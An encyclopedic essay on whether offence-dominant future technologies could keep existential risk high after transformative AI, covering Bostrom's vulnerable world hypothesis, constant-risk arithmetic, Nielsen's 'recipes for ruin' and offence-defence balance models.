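# Offence-dominant future technologies and lasting catastrophic risk after transformative AI

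## The question of danger after the arrival of advanced AI

A technology is offence-dominant when causing a given harm with it takes far fewer resources than reliably preventing that harm. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that future inventions could be both offence-dominant and destructive enough to end civilisation, so that a small group could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reliably stop. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reject the common view that humanity will either fail to make AI systems pursue the goals it intends and lose control for good, or succeed and use AI to solve its other problems. The possibility of offence-dominant technologies complicates this view because, even if humanity succeeds, later inventions might prolong the risk of catastrophe.

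The question here assumes that humanity has survived two other dangers: AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own disempower humanity, and conflict among AI systems.

A version of the question predates AI research. In 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society can survive or must destroy itself (quoted in the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis*). In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom extended this worry from atomic war to invention in general, suggesting that continued technological development may at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world order changes greatly.

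### Why AI makes the question more pressing

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists several ways an AI system could qualify. One is by doing all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology, which then drives the transition. In that case, the dangerous inventions could come soon after the AI.

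MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century's worth of technological progress within ten years. Their model starts from total research effort and allows for diminishing returns, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. They calculate that, even with these diminishing returns, a 600-fold increase in research effort over a decade would produce a century's worth of progress in that time. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, far too slowly to reach that level. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once AI has matched human researchers, or about ten-millionfold in a decade.

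Thinking is only part of research. Drug trials take time, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that average progress does not depend on the slowest field, that simulations can replace some experiments, and that with so much more thinking available, people could design the remaining experiments far better. To allow for these bottlenecks, they raise the required growth in effort to ten-thousandfold, which is still far below the ten-millionfold increase. In a footnote, they try a harsher model, in which extra researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that can only run one after another. In that model, the ten-millionfold increase speeds up research by little more than tenfold, even before accounting for discoveries getting harder to find, and they concede that the case no longer seems clear.

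The argument for lasting danger needs invention to continue, but it doesn't need a full century of progress to happen in a decade. Faster progress mainly leaves less time to prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first bomb test, and a Cuban missile crisis that lasts 31 hours. They think an accelerated decade might bring weapons such as engineered pathogens and insect-sized armed drones, one for every living person, which would all fit inside one large aircraft hangar. They expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to rise significantly "for many years", but note that technology can also protect.

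Many years is not for ever, and fast progress also brings the end of progress closer. Technological maturity is the state in which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. In a passage from *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*, the philosopher Toby Ord sees some hope in such a limit, because a civilisation that has reached it stops introducing new technological risks. However, dangers that had already been invented would remain. If one of them were cheap to use, and physics allowed no defence against it, a mature civilisation could not hope for a new invention to protect it. Bostrom calls a world in that position permanently vulnerable.

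### Constant risk over many centuries

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what the future could have been worth. Risk per century, written r, is the probability that such a catastrophe happens in a given century, if none has happened before it. When r is the same in every century, each one multiplies the chance of survival by 1 − r, so the chance of surviving t centuries is (1 − r)^t. Adding up the chances of reaching each successive century gives the expected lifetime:

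1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r centuries.

(That total includes the century in which the catastrophe strikes.)

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 1 in 38,000 | practically nil | 10 centuries |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 | 100 centuries |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 1,000 centuries |

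A risk of 0.1% per century is low by present standards. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, cites Ord's estimate of one in six for the period up to 2100. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk from natural causes below about one in a thousand per century, because humanity has already lasted 2,000 centuries. That record is informative because the chance of lasting so long would have been about two in a billion at a risk of 1% per century, and about one in seven at 0.1%. Yet a civilisation that got all its risks down to 0.1% per century and held them there could expect to last only another 100,000 years, half of humanity's age so far. Russell told the Lords that it was "not enough to make war rare", and the same applies to any catastrophe that a civilisation can suffer only once.

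The chance of avoiding existential catastrophe forever depends on the sum of the risks over the whole future, which can stay small if risk keeps falling. Ord considers a risk that starts at 1% and drops by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is then a little over 90%, because the risks over all future centuries add up to only 10%. A constant risk can also add up to little if it is tiny compared with the time available. *What is existential security* gives the example of one chance in 100 trillion per year, which comes to a total risk of about 1% over a trillion years.

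The time of perils hypothesis is the view that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that some planetary civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and come through safely, while others perish. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper quantifies the hypothesis as fewer than 50 centuries of elevated risk, followed by less than 1% risk per century. As the table shows, the later risk would have to be far below 1% per century for the future to be very long.

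People who think existential risk is high today usually blame the destructive power of modern technology. Thorstad points out that this reasoning, taken by itself, suggests that risk will rise, because later technology will be more powerful still. He examines the usual grounds for expecting risk to fall, such as growing wisdom, and finds them too weak. But he leaves aside, as too large for a single paper, the possibility that AI ends the perilous period, for instance by putting civilisation under one entity capable of managing the risks. In a forum version of the work, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he likewise limits his verdict to arguments that do not appeal to AI. So even if his criticism is right, it does not settle what happens after a successful AI transition.

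### The argument for lasting danger

The case that risk would stay high has four premises.

1. Some technologies within a civilisation's reach let a few actors cause catastrophe.
2. For some of these technologies, defence never catches up.
3. Many independent actors remain, some of them malicious or mistaken.
4. Small risks accumulate.

Risk therefore stays high unless someone controls the actors, civilisation foresees the dangerous technologies and avoids them, or motives converge until nobody wants to use such technologies.

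The premises keep risk per century from falling towards zero, but they do not show that it is high. Its level depends on how easy the catastrophe is to cause and how many actors could cause it. Over a long enough future the level hardly matters, because any constant risk makes catastrophe almost certain. It matters much more to someone who cares mostly about the next thousand years, over which a 10% risk per century makes ruin probable, while a 0.1% risk leaves a 99% chance of survival.

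The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* summarises the most general support for the first premise, Bostrom's conjecture that civilisation will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow if research does not cease. If the conjecture is right, the premise requires only that one suitable technology be physically possible. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, discusses one candidate, mirror life, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Mirror life would consist of organisms built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those in all known life. Existing enzymes might be unable to break these organisms down, and in the worst case they could crowd out everything else on Earth. Amodei acknowledges substantial scientific uncertainty about whether mirror life could be created and what it would do. His main worry about biology is an attack that kills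 millions. Such an attack would be horrific, but civilisation could recover from it, and the arithmetic above applies only to catastrophes from which it could not. The argument for a lasting existential risk therefore has to rely on more speculative technologies.

People disagree most about the second premise, which is easily confused with a weaker claim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a long halt to the most advanced AI development, contains both. It states the premise when it says that some technologies developed with AI will probably be cheap to use offensively and infeasibly difficult to defend against. It also makes the weaker claim that attack may outpace defence at first, even where defence eventually wins. A temporary lag would create a dangerous period, as the time of perils hypothesis predicts,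 but the danger would last only if defence never caught up.

Amodei's account of biological weapons illustrates how hard it is to tell a temporary lag in defence from a permanent one while defence is still behind. Pathogens spread by themselves, whereas defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across huge numbers of people very quickly. He calls this an asymmetry between attack and defence, but allows that future technology could shift the balance towards defence. Present-day evidence of this sort cannot show that defence will never catch up. However, one lasting vulnerability would be enough for the premise to hold, even if a civilisation had closed all the others.

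The third premise concerns people, or whatever actors a later civilisation contains. Amodei observes that few people today have both the ability and the wish to cause mass death. A trained virologist is unlikely to want to, and a disturbed loner who does want to usually lacks the skill and discipline. Powerful AI could supply the skill. He takes seriously the reply that most such people would not bother, because a biological attack takes months of patience and may well infect the attacker. But he thinks this is weak protection, since even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". Actors could also cause a disaster by mistake, and their number could become enormous if humanity spreads beyond the solar system. Jordan Stone, in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), imagines potentially hundreds of thousands of independent actors, any of which might eventually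 set off a disaster that destroys a galactic civilisation.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, expects the opposite. In a 2022 comment that EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes, he argues that existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Some of his reasons amount to denying the second premise. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation would make civilisation immune to biological threats, and local production would let supply chains regrow after a disruption. He also expects space settlement to protect against local disasters, though it would not protect against disasters that can spread between settlements. Finally, he argues that AI police systems could enforce the same treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. If that is what makes the future safe, the argument for lasting danger still stands, because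 control of the actors is one of the exceptions in its conclusion. The remaining disagreement is about how likely such control is and what its downsides would be.

Control could mean surveillance thorough enough to catch every attempt, or a singleton, a world order with one highest-level decision-maker able to solve all major coordination problems and prevent threats to its own rule. Foresight requires someone to recognise the dangerous technology before anyone builds it, and everyone able to build it must then refrain. A convergence of motives would be the least coercive option, since nobody would need to monitor people or forbid anything they wanted to do. It would remove malicious actors, but well-meaning people could still destroy their civilisation by accident.

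## The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's 2019 paper gives the best-known version of the idea that some attainable technology would let a few people cause a catastrophe. He compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. Most of the balls pulled out so far are white (beneficial), and the rest are shades of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody knows whether the urn contains one, and nobody could put it back, because people cannot un-invent things. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, so a black ball could also be an ideology or a way of organising people.

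### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example changes one fact about nuclear physics. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

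Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Even if he had persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, some of the physicists who lost their jobs would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments might try to control the ingredients after the first few cities are destroyed. They could not eliminate metal, but they could confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, and execute people on the spot for possessing these materials. In his pessimistic version, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is able to build a bomb any more. People would still remember how, and the danger would return as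 soon as they relearned how to make glass and electricity.

Each of these attackers could destroy a city but not civilisation, so the danger comes from how many of them there would be. Bostrom calls the few actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that they include more than one person in a million. In a population of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people.

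### The exact claim

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly the present world order, and it has three features.

1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
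2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, least of all where states' vital security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motives. A large population of actors has a wide and recognisably human range of motives. Many want money, power, status or comfort, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

The third feature may not persist after transformative AI arrives. The physicist Michael Nielsen remarks in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that terms such as "governance" and "diverse motivations" might have no clear meaning for life forms very different from humans. A civilisation in which AI systems make most decisions would raise the same difficulty.

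Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as losing 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, and it is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The economic threshold is also far outside experience, since world output fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when a danger would justify drastic changes to the world order. He thinks even people who distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could stop the occasional destruction of whole regions.

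He also defines a stronger version, in which the default outcome at some level of technology is an existential catastrophe. The case for lasting existential risk needs this stronger version, and evidence for the ordinary one does not automatically support it, because a civilisation could lose 15% of its people and recover. The ordinary version might still lead to the stronger one through repeated collapse. In the pessimistic story about easy nukes, knowledge of the bomb survives the collapse, so civilisation might never again get safely past the level of glass and batteries. No single war would cause human extinction, but an endless cycle of wars could still destroy most of the value humanity's future could have had.

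### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes illustrate what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly devastate civilisation. A more destructive technology can qualify even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape destruction, and Bostrom doubts that the technology would qualify. If they could instead make a pathogen in that year that kills billions after a single release, it would qualify, and he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

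In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have strong incentives to use a destructive capability, even if only a few states possess it. Bostrom's example is a nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker. During the Cold War, strategists believed that nobody could find and sink all of a rival's missile submarines, so an attacker had to expect retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have been relatively unharmed. Each government would then have had reason to strike first, for fear that the other would.

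A Type-2b vulnerability arises from a great many small harms. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to greenhouse gases that emissions which would warm the real one by 3°C would warm it by 15 or 20°C. Each driver or factory owner contributes very little, and does so for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience. Bostrom guesses that even a saving of less than 1% of annual income might induce half the world's population to take up a practice that would devastate civilisation at that scale.

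Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability involves an accident caused by a hidden danger, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. To distinguish this type from reckless races between rivals, Bostrom requires that the people involved would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated, because they wrongly expected the benefits to outweigh the harms.

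Of these types of vulnerability, only easy mass destruction is a clear case of offence dominance. A safe first strike may also involve offence dominance if no affordable defence can stop the missiles, but the main problem there is the incentive to attack. Bostrom notes that the same weapons would be far less alarming if the rivals were on the same terms as Finland and Sweden. Extreme warming and physics accidents have no attacker at all. The vulnerable world hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology were offence-dominant, so only part of the support for it helps an argument from offence dominance to lasting danger. However, if people discovered a possible physics accident before it happened, and it was easy to trigger, anyone in the apocalyptic residual could use it as a weapon, which would make it a case of easy mass destruction.

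### Temporary and permanent vulnerability

A vulnerability lasts from when someone discovers the dangerous capability until protection becomes reasonably affordable, or until civilisation regresses so far that it can no longer cause the harm. Regression might not be enough, since stockpiled weapons can outlast the factories that made them. If no protective technology is possible and civilisation does not regress, the world is permanently vulnerable. Bostrom suggests that protection against nuclear explosions may be impossible, in which case easily made nuclear weapons would have been a permanent vulnerability.

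Bostrom distinguishes closing a vulnerability from stabilising the world against it. A cheap, universal vaccine could close a vulnerability to one pathogen, and people could then stop worrying about that pathogen. Stabilisation leaves the dangerous capability in existence but changes society so that nobody uses it. If a vulnerability can never be closed, stabilisation is the only option, and whatever arrangement provides it has to last as long as civilisation does.

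Bostrom says the hypothesis, if true, would be bad news but would not mean that civilisation will be devastated, because stabilisation is possible in principle. He considers four ways to achieve it: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing that relies on near-universal surveillance, and effective global governance. He expects little from the first two. Stopping invention everywhere is hardly realistic, and he thinks the resulting stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He offers no overall judgement on whether the benefits of the surveillance and governance would outweigh their drawbacks.

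Bostrom's doubt about changing motives rests on a short calculation. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a future technology. It might be one or many thousands. Suppose each order of magnitude is about equally likely. Halving the apocalyptic residual then helps only if the old number of attackers would have been enough and the new number is not. A factor of two is 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so halving the residual removes 10% of the risk if the dangerous possibilities span three orders of magnitude, and 5% if they span six. These results are in line with the figures Bostrom gives.

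The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant fraction of it, and he worries that heavy surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. He does not estimate the size of this effect, and his main illustration is a novel, Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. If, by Bostrom's arithmetic, halving the residual lowers the risk only slightly, then doubling it would raise the risk only slightly, so oppression would have to multiply the number of would-be destroyers many times to make a large difference.

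### Could any evidence refute it?

Nothing people could observe in the near future would show the hypothesis to be false. If civilisation survives another thousand years, the fatal capability may still lie ahead. If it builds powerful policing and global governance and then survives, the hypothesis may still be true, because it makes an exception for civilisations that leave the semi-anarchic condition. The best evidence against it would be a civilisation that had reached technological maturity, stayed semi-anarchic for a long time, and never suffered devastation. Even that civilisation might just have been lucky, since extremely likely outcomes don't always happen.

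Confirming the hypothesis would be almost as hard. According to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, statistics cannot settle whether it is true until someone draws a black ball or empties the urn. Nielsen says that even if a cheap invention wiped everyone out, that would not prove the outcome had been nearly inevitable.

David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) gives another reason why the vulnerable world hypothesis is hard to refute. Even if someone proved that no single invention could destroy civilisation by default, the hypothesis could still be true, because many harmless inventions might together make civilisation so fragile that an ordinary shock brings it down. If a system needs all of its N parts, and each fails independently with probability F, the chance of a breakdown is 1 − (1 − F)^N. With a hundred parts and a 1% failure rate,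 that comes to 63%. In Manheim's more modest real example, carmakers discovered after the 2011 tsunami in Japan that their various suppliers of metallic paint all got pigment from the same factory. He also names conditions under which fragility would stop growing. One of them, resources so abundant that spare capacity costs almost nothing, could well hold after transformative AI.

The hypothesis is harder still to test because it leaves "sufficiently" loosely defined and sets no time limit. If "sufficiently" meant "enough to avoid devastation", any civilisation that survived would have exited the semi-anarchic default condition sufficiently, and the hypothesis could never be wrong. The condition's three features prevent this, because an observer can check for them without knowing whether civilisation survives, but Bostrom does not specify how much policing or governance counts as an exit.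 Without a time limit, a permanent vulnerability with a 0.1% chance of devastation per century fits the definition, on a literal reading, as well as easy nukes do, because it would make devastation extremely likely over a million years. Bostrom's examples suggest that he has much faster destruction in mind.

The hypothesis is still meaningful. Claims that something will eventually become possible are often hard to refute by waiting, but people can still judge them using what they know of physics, biology and engineering. Nielsen takes this view and proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any attainable capabilities would make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under semi-anarchy. He deliberately leaves a range of positions between the two hypotheses. A world in the middle of that range would still be dangerous,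 because even a modest risk adds up if it recurs every century.

Bostrom says that arguing for the hypothesis is not a primary purpose of his paper, and that whether the hypothesis is true is an open question. He adds only that, given the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be "at all confident" that it is false. This is compatible with thinking the hypothesis as likely to be false as true.

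### Recipes for ruin

Easy nukes are impossible as far as anyone knows, but Nielsen tries to show that real physics could hold similar surprises. He uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, easily executed procedures that would be nearly impossible to govern and could end humanity or do catastrophic damage. This idea is narrower than Bostrom's because it covers only easy mass destruction.

Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and a surface covered in magnesium sand, each grain sealed in a thin layer of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and keep burning with the oxygen. Anyone who produced a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that spread across the sand and burned everything in its path. The idea would seem absurd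 to the inhabitants until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, by which point the fire would be trivial to start. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example needs only to be roughly right to illustrate how a civilisation could be safe because of its ignorance and have no way of noticing this.

Experts on Earth have misjudged such possibilities too. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry, yet he predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". Nielsen also calculates that the energy in one kiloton, about four trillion joules, would cost around $50,000 as electricity. By one estimate, the American B83 bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 money, including its development. Small groups lack nuclear weapons because plutonium and enriched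 uranium are scarce, evidently not because of the energy required, and a better method of enrichment could weaken this protection. For this reason, Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers.

These examples make it more plausible that unknown recipes exist, but they don't show that any do. Nielsen also abandoned his early view that physics and the current state of technology settle the question. Whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on the immune systems exposed to it, and fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire brigades and fire-resistant materials. Whether an invention is a black ball or a grey one might therefore depend on the century.

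### Is the urn misleading?

Ćirković thinks the urn metaphor makes invention look far too random. Engineers develop each technology step by step from neighbouring ones, so in his view people could map the possibilities in advance, find the black balls, and leave them in the urn. He compares Bostrom to a motorist who despairs because his car has tens of thousands of parts, when a good mechanic would know where to look. The comparison is a little unfair, because Bostrom despairs only of stopping invention altogether, which he thinks would be impractical and sacrifice too much. He favours avoiding particular lines of research, and he admits that this makes no sense if the colour of every ball is a complete surprise.

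Bostrom therefore revises the urn metaphor. The balls might have textures that give a clue to their colour, and elastic bands might join some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. The urn is probably a long tube, because some inventions have to come before others. A crowd is reaching into it, hoping for "gold and glory, and citations". In a footnote, Ćirković calls this a "mild deviation", but that understates the change, because by giving the balls textures Bostrom concedes most of Ćirković's point about randomness.

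*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1955 considered whether harmful technologies could be held back selectively. He thought technologies and their underlying sciences were so intertwined that, in the long run, only ending all technological progress could hold back the harmful ones. He said attempts to keep military science separate from open science had worked for perhaps half a decade at a time.

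Ćirković has a better argument about the wording of the hypothesis. "If technological development continues" could mean that it continues in some directions or in all of them. A civilisation that kept inventing but permanently avoided the dangerous branches would be a counterexample if the phrase means "in some directions". It would not be one if the phrase means "in all directions", because it would have restricted its technology, which is one of the ways Bostrom lists to stabilise the world. The disagreement is therefore partly about wording. The remaining question is whether anyone could keep a dangerous branch closed for ever, given Bostrom's conjecture that a civilisation which continues its research eventually obtains every capability that physics allows.

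*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes a different criticism, which is that one ball can change the colour of another, so the draws are not independent. Suppose an urn holds one black ball and one white ball that is its antidote. People who draw one at a time have an even chance of drawing the black ball first, without protection, but they are safe if they draw both together. Broader and faster research could therefore reduce danger by producing antidotes earlier and shortening the time each vulnerability stays open.

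Bostrom already accepts that vulnerabilities can close, so the dispute is over the essay's assumption that every black ball has an antidote. The essay supports this assumption by citing the general power of technology and the rarity of black balls, which it estimates at no more than about one in 500 million. But even a vast number of harmless inventions would not help if none of them disarmed the particular weapon. A permanent vulnerability is by definition a black ball without an antidote, and inventing faster would only bring it sooner.

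### What the clean record shows

No human civilisation seems to have been destroyed by its own inventions, and Bostrom attributes this to luck. The evidence for luck is strongest for nuclear war. He cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war during the Cold War. He also notes that prominent scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was always very low.

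Even if luck played no part in it, a clean record is weaker evidence of future safety than it seems. Suppose humanity has drawn n balls, none of them black, and at the start considered every share of black balls in the urn, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. The chance that the next m draws are also safe is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When n is large, the next draw is almost certain to be safe, but the chance of getting through another n draws safely is only about a half, and for 9n draws it is about a tenth. The starting assumption is debatable, because it gives no special weight to the possibility that the urn has no black balls. Someone who thought this likely at the start would be more optimistic.

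The calculation also assumes that past inventions are a fair sample of future ones, which they probably are not. Stone tools and spinning wheels reveal little about later technologies. Nielsen makes a related point about ice-nine, the fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. The fact that no such substance has formed naturally does not show that it is impossible, because only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules have ever occurred by chance. Someone who understood water well could search directly for the dangerous ones.

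Another problem is that only survivors can look back. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who rely on historical frequencies systematically underestimate catastrophes that would have left no observers, such as the largest asteroid impacts. Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), denies that the historical record is biased in this way. A simple case shows why one might doubt the bias. Of a thousand dangerous planets, 100 still have historians, while 990 of a thousand safe planets do. Every historian finds a record free of extinction, but only about one in eleven lives on a dangerous planet, so a historian who counts her own survival as evidence should conclude that her planet is probably safe. The reassurance that people draw from humanity's 2,000 centuries of survival depends on the difficult question of whether she is entitled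 to count it.

For the ordinary version of the hypothesis, this problem largely disappears. An event that killed 15% of humanity would leave survivors to record it, so the absence of such events since the invention of nuclear weapons is real but limited evidence. Researchers can also examine smaller attacks for signs that destruction is getting easier. The economist Robin Hanson, in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), had yet to see a data series showing that individuals or small groups were becoming more destructive. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend either. By Sandberg's measure of lethality per dollar, nuclear weapons are about equal to the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

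A flat trend is evidence against mass destruction already becoming steadily easier. It is weaker evidence against the possibility of a sudden discovery, since nobody could have foreseen the atomic bomb from records of bombings before 1945. Sandberg's observation also dates from 2018, before AI systems could do part of a support team's work.

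## What it means for attack to be easier than defence

Lethality per dollar, the measure Sandberg applied to rifles and nuclear weapons, includes only the attacker's costs. Whether a technology is offence-dominant also depends on how hard the attack is to stop. People use the term in at least four senses. It can mean that attacking costs less than defending, that an attack will probably succeed, that an attack does most of its damage before anyone can respond, or that whoever strikes first gains an advantage.

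### Four meanings of offence dominance

The idea comes from the study of war between states. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) calls a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis the classic work on it. Jervis was concerned with the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, and which gets worse when attack is easy. According to *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), Jervis considered both how much spending on attack achieves compared with spending on defence and how much a state gains by moving first. Most later writers kept only the comparison of spending.

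Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an invader must spend $3 million to beat an army that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Van Evera also suggests measuring the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. He calls a period offence-dominant when conquest is easier than usual, because he thinks it is almost never easier to conquer than to defend. Calling future technologies offence-dominant is a much stronger claim, since it requires attack to be far cheaper than prevention.

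In conventional war, the different senses in which attack can be easier than defence tend to hold at the same time. Van Evera imagines a surprise attack that turns a 2:1 disadvantage in forces into a 2:1 advantage. The surprise achieves little if conquest takes a 3:1 advantage, but it decides the war if conquest takes only 1.5:1. So when conquest is easier, striking first is also more of an advantage.

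Nuclear weapons are offence-dominant in some senses but not in others. Stopping a large missile attack would cost far more than launching one, most of the missiles would probably get through, and the destruction would be over before the victim could do much about it. But a state whose missile submarines survive the attack can retaliate, so striking first gains its enemy very little. This lets governments deter one another from using nuclear weapons.

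The advantage of striking first can also change while the other measures stay the same. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said that, for a time during the Cold War, American forces knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. If he was right, a first strike was more tempting than most strategists believed, even though missiles had not become cheaper or harder to intercept.

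Costs and probabilities also leave out how much each side wants to win. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton 2017) therefore compares benefits minus costs for each side. Its example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. By cost alone, defence had the advantage. But the programme mattered far more to both sides than the money they spent, and Slayton warns that a determined enemy may attack even when attacking costs more than defending.

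She thinks assessing the balance makes sense only for particular operations between particular adversaries. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, similarly doubts that a single definition is feasible, or even desirable. The same technology can also favour attack in one use and defence in another, as Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out about AI systems in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*.

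In the argument about lasting danger, attack is easier than defence if causing a catastrophe costs less than reliably preventing it. Even a large difference in cost is not enough to make the danger serious, because civilisation is so much richer than any small group. If an attack cost $1 million and preventing it cost $1 billion, a world economy of more than $100 trillion could afford the defence. But the world might not be able to protect itself if it had to spend that sum separately on each of a million targets, or if no amount of spending made the defence reliable enough. Defence against extinction-level pathogens has to be more reliable than defence in ordinary war, because an army that repels 99 assaults out of 100 has done very well, whereas even one such pathogen getting through would destroy civilisation.

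Conclusions about states may therefore not carry over. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states are worst off when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because they pay for large armies and the wars they do fight are big. When attackers have a high advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less costly. This is some comfort if the attacker wants territory, but not if it wants to destroy as much as possible.

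### Why the balance can shift as both sides spend more

Anyone who uses a fixed cost ratio tacitly assumes that if $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defence, then $6 million just beats $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop this assumption. They write the expected success of an attack as a function F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D the defender's, and ask what happens when both investments grow.

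Whether attack is easier than defence can depend on how many resources both sides have, even when the ratio is fixed. An attacker can go round half a wall along a border, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much. In 1940 Germany invaded France by going round the Maginot Line, the fortifications along part of France's eastern border. Cost seems to have been a significant reason France had not extended them. If both sides had had twice the resources, the defenders might have done better.

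Their model of a ground invasion makes this precise. The attacker can strike at any of ten places, and the defender, not knowing which, spreads its troops evenly. A unit is the largest force that can usefully fight at one place, and each defending soldier eliminates two attackers. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends everything to one place, meets a tenth of a unit, and gets 0.8 units through. With two or three units each, a total of 1.2 get through. With four each, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do, because the defender then has half a unit at every place, which is enough to stop the largest force that can usefully fight there. As both sides invest more, the advantage therefore shifts first towards the attacker and then towards the defender.

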